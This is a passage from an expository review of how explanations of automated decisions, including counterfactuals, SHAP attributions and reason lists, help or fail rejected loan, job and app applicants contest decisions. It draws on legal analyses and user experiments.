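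Incorrect feature values are stronger evidence that a rejection was wrong. A credit history may contain a duplicate entry, an employment record may be out of date, or a court judgment may belong to someone with the same name. If the applicant can prove the true values, and the model approves her on them, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the rejection was wrong by the bank's own rule. Their theorem assumes that the model always decides correctly, which no bank can promise. In practice, it is enough that the bank already lets the model decide, because it can then hardly reject the model's result for the correct data.

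An error helps an applicant contest the decision only if correcting it would change the outcome. Suppose the app in the invented store that has a 1 on all three features actually has a privacy-policy link. Correcting P lowers its risk from 6 to 3, but the store still rejects it. Applicants therefore need both a copy of their file and what-if access, which lets them have the model score a limited set of values that they specify.

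The third kind of evidence is relevant facts that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by an automated system might produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They also offer a theorem that the best possible model with extra features makes no more wrong decisions than the best possible model without them.

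The theorem as stated needs a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 80%, and its features put everyone at 85%. It approves everybody and is wrong about 15% of them. Extra evidence then shows that half of these people have a 75% chance of repaying and the other half 95%. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of applicants overall. It still benefits, because a threshold of 80% implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a lost good one. More evidence therefore helps the bank on average, but it can lead to more refusals of people who would have repaid.

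Two of the theorem's other assumptions are doubtful in a real dispute. It assumes that evidence is collected about everyone, but applicants will submit only what favours them. It also assumes that the bank has a model that includes the new facts. Usually the bank has no such model, so the applicant has to argue how much those facts should count. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation.

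All three kinds of evidence depend on a decision-maker that stands by its own principles and wants to correct departures from them. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses only that customer's interest payments, which may be less than the cost of a careful review. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interests often conflict but leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. They also set aside ethical objections, although a rejection can match the true probabilities and still be unjust if past discrimination shaped the records.

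### Mistakes that a counterfactual can reveal

Because Huang and Grote set a lower standard, they find more use for counterfactuals, though it varies with the kind of mistake.

Discrimination is the most promising case for contesting a decision. A statement that a job-seeker would have got an interview if he had been white can be sufficient ground for a challenge, even if a smaller change would also have worked. Huang and Grote imagine a job-seeker, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure, but Kenji should still be able to rely on the statement about race.

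Changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test the characteristics in every combination as well as singly. That takes seven tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

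A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that his diagnosis is relevant evidence that was overlooked, but only if he knows about diet, anaemia and his own disorder.

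Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to reveal errors in the data. If the bank told Aisha, the mortgage applicant, what debt-to-income ratio would have got her approved, and her actual ratio was already lower, she would notice that the bank had recorded it incorrectly. But the bank might instead send her a counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking them to confirm the entries. Selbst and Barocas noted earlier that the original proposal for counterfactual explanations has only one example of a counterfactual leading to a challenge, and that it involves inaccurate or missing data, not a faulty inference by the model.

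### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose that applicants choose their own counterfactuals, through a limited number of queries, because nobody can tell in advance which ones an applicant will need. Kyle Behm, the job-seeker with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him the job, and whether being of a different race would have. Letting applicants choose also makes it harder for an employer to send only the counterfactuals that suit it.

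Applicants may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows everything about his life except which part of it causes the pain. They suggest that case workers help applicants choose their queries, since case workers would know the law, the model and earlier disputes. An applicant with few queries could test the most likely suspicion first or spread the queries over different kinds of features.

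Someone with such access could, after enough queries, reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Eight queries would reveal the invented store's whole rule. A larger model is safer unless it is simple. If a lender adds up fixed points for 20 yes-or-no features and reports the total, 21 well-chosen queries would recover every point value. Reporting only the decision reveals less. Privacy protection methods also require a cap on queries, which reduces the applicant's chance of finding the fault.

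Applicants could also use the answers to game the system, and Huang and Grote expect this to be easiest for people who are already privileged. Case workers cost money, and companies will object that they have to reveal trade secrets or meet a higher standard than human decision-makers do. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable.

Some queries carry more risk of gaming than others. An applicant who asks for a new score on a corrected income, and can document that income, learns little that would help her cheat. Questions about race or age also help little with gaming, since people can't readily change either. A lender could therefore answer both kinds of query fairly freely and limit how many open-ended questions it answers about features that applicants control.

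### Reasons chosen by the opposing party

The organisation that made the disputed decision normally chooses the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this prevents the explanation from serving its purpose. When a hospital and a software company examine a diagnostic model together, both want the most informative explanation. A bank facing a complaint would prefer one that the customer can't dispute, and it can often find one without lying.

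The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large share of the importance, while a method that scores features using counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, any of which the bank could truthfully send.

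The bank can also change the decision or the reasons for it by choosing a different model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions. For the other 6%, the result depended on which model the analyst picked, an example of predictive multiplicity. Even where the two models agreed, their SHAP explanations could differ. In another test, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a sensible-looking attribution is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

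Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but the further claim that explanations are then useless is too strong. Even if several explanations can be correct, others can still be false. A rejection letter that cites a missing privacy-policy link when the link was there would be false under any method. Applicants also usually have no access to the model, so even a selective list of reasons may be their first hint of where to look.

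### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European data protection law whether such explanations would help a bank's customer. They contacted about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of roughly half an hour. Participants took the role of an internal legal consultant at a bank where a random forest had rejected two loan applicants, one correctly and one by mistake. Every participant saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual case, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of if-then rules from the LORE method.

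Most found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The table summarises their opinions on two tasks.

| Explanation | Lets the customer contest the decision | Lets the customer check that it was lawful and fair |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Local SHAP | Evenly divided | Clearly inadequate |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | Adequate, by a small majority | Inadequate |
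| Rules (LORE) | Inadequate or undecided | Divided |

The experts' comments suggest why counterfactuals did best. One pointed out that the table of values lets customers check "that their data are entered correctly", though Huang and Grote think a copy of the file would serve that purpose better. Another found the table helpful for improving one's creditworthiness but not for assessing the risk of discrimination. Participants remarked that with the local SHAP charts, customers would at least know where to inquire further.

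The experts' answers differed little between correct and mistaken rejections. This fits the theory, since an explanation of a mistaken rejection looks much like any other. But the support is weak because the experts were judging the explanations, not trying to detect the mistake. Only four people assessed the rules and six assessed the counterfactuals, so the small majorities mean little.

On the questionnaire, the experts did not think the explanations set the bank's interests against the customer's. In the interviews they disagreed, and one saw "conflicts in many dimensions". State and colleagues assumed in their scenario that the bank gives truthful explanations voluntarily, so the scenario excludes part of what worries Bordt and colleagues.

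### A permission the app never requested

Suppose the invented store recorded S = 1 for the rejected app by mistake. The app comes from a new account and has a privacy-policy link, but it does not ask to read text messages. With the correct value of S, its risk is 1 and the store should have accepted it.

Whether the developer discovers this from the letter depends on the reference. If the store compares the developer's app with the accepted app (0, 1, 0), the permission gets the whole difference of 2, and the letter would give it as the only reason. The developer would see at once that something was wrong. If the store compares it with (0, 0, 1), the permission gets nothing and the new account gets 3. The letter would then mention only the account, and the developer would have nothing to dispute because the account really is new. Both letters describe the store's calculation correctly, so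 a store that wanted to avoid complaints could truthfully send the second.

Even the first letter does not prove the mistake, because a developer whose app really does ask to read text messages would receive the same one. The attribution identifies an entry, but the developer also needs the value that the store recorded and proof of the true one, such as the list of permissions in the file that the store reviewed. If the developer has since uploaded a new version, the proof must concern the version that the store scored. With that proof, the store can run its rule again with S = 0, get a risk of 1 and reverse the rejection.

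### What to ask for

An applicant should ask for the recorded values first, because the applicant can check them without knowing how the model works, and an error in them that changed the decision is the clearest ground for reversal. The other requests depend on what the applicant suspects. The law guarantees only some of them, and an organisation may refuse the rest.

| Suspicion | What to request | What the applicant should supply |
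|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | Every value the system used, with its source and date and the formula for any ratio; a new score with the corrected values | Documents showing the true values at the time of the decision |
| The result was a matter of luck | The score, the threshold, and the share of equally good models that would have approved | Confirmation that the recorded data are correct |
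| The model does not fit the case | The features that counted against the applicant; a review by a person with authority to reverse the decision | Facts the model left out, and an argument for why they matter |
| The decision was discriminatory | The model's decision with protected characteristics changed, singly and together; records of how the developers chose the features and the outcome to predict | Where the feature is not itself protected, evidence linking it to a protected characteristic and showing that it has little bearing on the decision |
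| The reasons were selective | The method, reference and model version behind them; the result with other defensible references; a test of the model by an outside examiner | Any mismatch between the stated reasons and the file |

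## What studies of recipients have found

An applicant's next step depends on how they read the reasons they receive. Researchers have studied this mostly in online experiments. Some asked whether people liked an explanation or thought the decision fair. Others tested whether people could predict the model's decisions or choose a change that would reverse one. The most important outcome for an applicant is whether they can correct something and then get a better decision, but this is also the hardest to measure.

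A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the next. A borrower may find a letter helpful and still misjudge what the lender would accept. Another may predict the lender's decisions correctly but choose a change that takes years, or choose a suitable change but lack the money to make it.

Many proposed methods have never been tested with users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included a user test and that 7% compared different methods.

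### Whether people like an explanation

*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people prefer explanations that recommend an action. Paid online workers saw 15 loan decisions, nine refusals and six approvals, and acted as the loan officer writing to the customer. For each decision, they ranked three explanations of similar length. One was a plain counterfactual, such as the income needed for approval. Another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as reducing total debt.

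The 54 participants whose answers were analysed ranked the specific action first in 49% of cases, the general one in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced this difference (p < 0.001), but participants were far from unanimous. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.25. In one case, where a customer was refused for low income, many participants preferred the plain counterfactual because they found it "condescending" to tell someone to get a better job. The study measured only which letter people would rather send, so it doesn't show whether a borrower who received it would act on it.

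*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows a rejected loan applicant several plans that would lead to approval. The applicant can mark a feature as hard to change, set an acceptable range for it or limit the number of changes, and the tool calculates new plans. In an observational study with a hypothetical loan, 41 paid online workers found the tool usable and useful, and they preferred personalised plans to generic ones. The study had no randomised comparison, so these ratings cannot show whether the tool leads to better choices than an ordinary rejection letter.

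According to the usage records, participants who tried hypothetical values in the tool found counterintuitive patterns in the model, which often puzzled them. This gives some support to Huang and Grote's proposal that applicants should be able to query the model, although a strange pattern is not in itself a reason to reverse a decision.

Perceived fairness depends on more than the explanation. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that two studies found the highest perceived fairness when an explanation combined feature importance with a counterfactual. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), by contrast, found that the scenario mattered more than the type of explanation. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports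 an experiment in which people thought a procedure was fairer if they could contest the result, but which found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research indicating that perceived fairness can affect whether people accept a decision or contest it. A letter that makes a rejection seem fair could therefore discourage an applicant who has good grounds for a challenge. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that researchers should study the effect of explanations on perceived fairness together with people's ability to contest the decision. Researchers could, for example, give some participants a mistaken rejection and others a correct one, then see who challenges it.

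### Whether people understand the model

Researchers often test understanding by showing people some explained decisions and then asking them to predict new ones. VanNostrand and colleagues describe several such studies of feature importance. Cheng and colleagues used stacked bars to show how much each feature counted in a college admissions decision. People who saw the bars understood the model better than people who got no explanation, but did not feel they understood it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that global importance helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at detecting its mistakes. An explanation with both effects could help an applicant plan a second attempt while making it harder to notice that the first decision was wrong.

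Counterfactuals have not clearly done better on this kind of test. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved understanding of a model that predicts reoffending about as much as feature importance did. In an experiment with an image classifier, *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) found that people who saw counterfactuals differed in accuracy from a control group by 0.28 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.258).

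*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two wordings of the same reason for an app's judgment about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The counterfactual wording was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the causal wording was that she was under it because she had drunk little. The causal wording resembles an ordinary stated reason, except that it also gives the direction. Other participants saw the same cases relabelled as judgments about whether a chemical was safe to handle, a subject on which they would have few beliefs.

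In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decision on 16 new cases. They rated the counterfactuals as more helpful (p < 0.001), and the wording accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors. But the wording did not detectably affect how accurately they predicted the decisions (p = 0.71). They were right about 66% of the time on alcohol and 56% on chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Warren and colleagues similarly found in *Features of Explainability* (2022) that participants considered counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but that counterfactuals improved accuracy only slightly more.

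In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had seen counterfactual explanations matched the app's decisions more often (p = 0.03), but the wording explained only about 3% of the remaining variation. The advantage held only for cases the app judged safe, where the confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 24 percentage points. On cases it judged unsafe, people who had seen causal explanations did better, with an interval of 1 to 15 points.

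Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation may have more influence if it explicitly mentions the bad outcome, as a causal explanation does when the news is bad. If so, a plain reason might suit a rejection better than a counterfactual. But the counterfactuals may have made people more willing to drive, which would also make them right more often on safe cases and wrong more often on unsafe ones. The overall advantage of counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence that they help rejected applicants.

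Two further experiments, with 370 people in total, reversed the app's decisions so that every decision was wrong. Participants found the explanations about alcohol less helpful than those about chemicals, presumably because they could tell that the decisions about alcohol made no sense. Celar and Byrne mention finance and recruitment as areas where people may lack prior beliefs. Like the people who judged the chemicals, a rejected borrower may therefore have little basis for noticing a mistake.

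VanNostrand and colleagues varied the amount of information instead of the wording. They randomly assigned 252 paid participants to different explanations of mock loan refusals. Some saw a single value for each feature that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854. Others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, and the lender's model would approve any application whose values all fell within their ranges. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved.

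People who saw ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who saw single values. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 4.3 for the difference. People who saw ranges also felt that they understood the system better, which in this study matched their test results. There was no detectable difference in understanding between explanations given as tables, sentences or number lines, although people worked faster with number lines than with sentences.

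People shown single values were at a disadvantage because many of the questions concerned applications that did not match those values exactly. Of the 125 people in this group, 45 assumed that an application close to the stated values would probably succeed, which the model did not guarantee. Real borrowers face the same difficulty, since they rarely hit a target exactly. The borrower described earlier, who could have lost the loan by paying down too much card debt, would have needed the ranges.

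### Whether people choose a change that works

Understanding a model is useful for recourse only if it leads to a good choice. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), Kuhl and colleagues studied such choices with a game. Players fed leaves from five plants to a group of aliens, and a model used the combination to calculate how much the group would grow or shrink. Over 12 rounds, all players regularly saw a summary of their past choices. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw counterfactuals, combinations that would have produced better results.

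In the first experiment, growth depended on three of the plants. None of the 19 players without counterfactuals had more than the minimum of two aliens at the end. The 20 players with counterfactuals improved, and from the ninth round they were ahead by at least 1.7 standard deviations. A second experiment, in which only two plants mattered, compared 22 players who saw counterfactuals with 21 who did not. The players who saw them were again ahead, by at least 1.5 standard deviations from the fifth round. These effect sizes are imprecise because there were so few players, but the advantage appeared in both experiments.

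In the second experiment, however, players shown counterfactuals were no better at naming the plants that mattered (p = 0.55). They could get a better result by copying the suggested combinations without working out the rule. An applicant can also copy advice that suits their situation, but needs to know more about the rule to adapt it.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group of 40 players saw the closest combination that would have done better. Another 34 saw only combinations that occurred in the model's training data. The first group did better in the last two rounds, by 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected the second kind to be easier to learn from. Ratings alone would not have revealed this difference, because the two groups rated the helpfulness of their explanations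 almost equally, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The result may not apply to loans, because borrowers, unlike new players of the alien-feeding game, have some idea of which changes are realistic.

Of these experiments, the ones in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) come closest to a real second application. Paid participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each CV showed zero to five stars for each of four skills, and each course a student took added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted at the next attempt in as few semesters as possible, because the student was at risk of eviction.

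The model had no information about the timetable or the student's urgency. In some tasks, a participant who followed the explanation would finish in two semesters, but in others it would take three, even though a different choice of courses would have taken two. The timetable represents circumstances that a lender or employer cannot see, such as childcare that keeps a borrower from working more hours.

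Every participant saw two formats in different tasks. One was always a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the principal reasons in a credit notice. The table compares this list with the other format in each experiment. The middle columns count only accepted applications in tasks where the timetable conflicted with the explanation. An effect size r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

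| Other format | Participants | Accepted: list / other | Semesters in conflicting tasks: list / other | Effect on semesters, r (95% interval) | Preferred the other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 77.2% / 78.5% | 2.47 / 2.90 | 0.61 (0.47 to 0.71) | 74% |
| Bar chart of importance | 100 | 79.2% / 81.0% | 2.52 / 2.62 | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.44) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 72.3% / 88.1% | 2.36 / 2.95 | 0.75 (0.68 to 0.82) | 75% |

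Neither a single counterfactual nor the bar chart detectably raised the acceptance rate, though the interval for the single counterfactual's effect (0 to 0.25) is consistent with a small benefit. Two counterfactuals raised the rate by about 16 percentage points, a large effect (r = 0.51, interval 0.36 to 0.65).

But when the timetable conflicted with the explanation, students were accepted later with either counterfactual format than with the list. Most participants followed a counterfactual closely even when it delayed the student. Many of those given the list skipped a skill whose courses came too late and chose the next one down. When the timetable did not conflict, acceptance came slightly sooner with the single counterfactual than with the list (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

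In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the other format to the list. This was true even of the bar chart, which delayed students slightly and brought no clear benefit. Participants praised counterfactuals for being specific, and some who preferred the list felt that it left them more choice.

These results probably make lists of reasons look more useful than they would be in a real notice. The students could improve all four skills, and a higher level was always better, so participants knew the direction of every change. A credit notice need not state this. The list also ranked the skills by their overall weight in the model, not by their contribution to one student's result. In the simulations on credit data, by contrast, SHAP and LIME lists often contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

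The experiments also had no group without an explanation, so they do not show how much the list helped. Upadhyay and colleagues chose CVs that would seldom be accepted after random changes, which suggests that participants used the list. They also arranged the conflict between the timetable and the advice, so the results show that a counterfactual can lead people to a worse plan, but not how often this happens in practice. They did not test a letter that gives the main reasons and then several changes that would work. Such a letter might combine the higher acceptance rate of the counterfactuals with the flexibility of the list.

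### Paid participants and real applicants

None of the participants in these experiments were waiting for a loan or a job. Singh and colleagues asked participants to write to imaginary customers, and Upadhyay and colleagues asked theirs to advise imaginary students for a bonus of at most ten cents per task. A real applicant has far more reason to study a letter and knows things about their own life that an experimenter can't supply. They may also be upset, or lack the time or money to act on what they read.

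Researchers usually exclude inattentive participants. Upadhyay and colleagues analysed 302 of the 373 people who completed their experiments, and the comparison of two kinds of counterfactual in the alien game used 74 of 100 participants. These exclusions make sense for testing an explanation, but lenders also send letters to people who skim them. Many participants had training or practice beforehand. VanNostrand and colleagues taught people to read the explanation, and Upadhyay and colleagues required a successful practice task. Applicants who receive a letter without such preparation would probably score lower.

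Differences between formats may carry over to real applicants better than the scores do, because the exclusions and training applied to all formats. But in the internship experiments, changing the timetable reversed which format was faster. A lender therefore cannot assume that the format that did best in an experiment will do best for its customers, whose circumstances vary much more.

None of the experiments described here followed a real applicant from a rejection letter to a second decision. The closest evidence comes from Lin's study, in which many of the removed iPhone apps later returned to the store. But the records do not show what reasons the developers received, and there is no comparison with similar developers who received different reasons, so the returns are weak evidence of whether the reasons helped.

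A lender or app store could test this directly by randomly assigning different letters to people it has already decided to reject. A US lender could not withhold the principal reasons from anyone entitled to them, but it could compare the usual notice with one that also lists several changes that would lead to approval. It should count everyone who received a letter, not just those who reapply, because if a letter is discouraging, only the strongest applicants might try again. It would also need to follow the new loans long enough to see whether borrowers repay them, since a borrower who is approved and then defaults may be worse off than before.

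A trial of how well letters help applicants contest mistaken rejections would need a different measure. Independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of rejections, including uncontested ones, to identify the mistaken ones. The lender could then compare how many of these applicants challenged after receiving each version of the letter, and how many of the challenged rejections it reversed. 'More complaints' would not necessarily mean a better letter, because many of the complaints may be unfounded.
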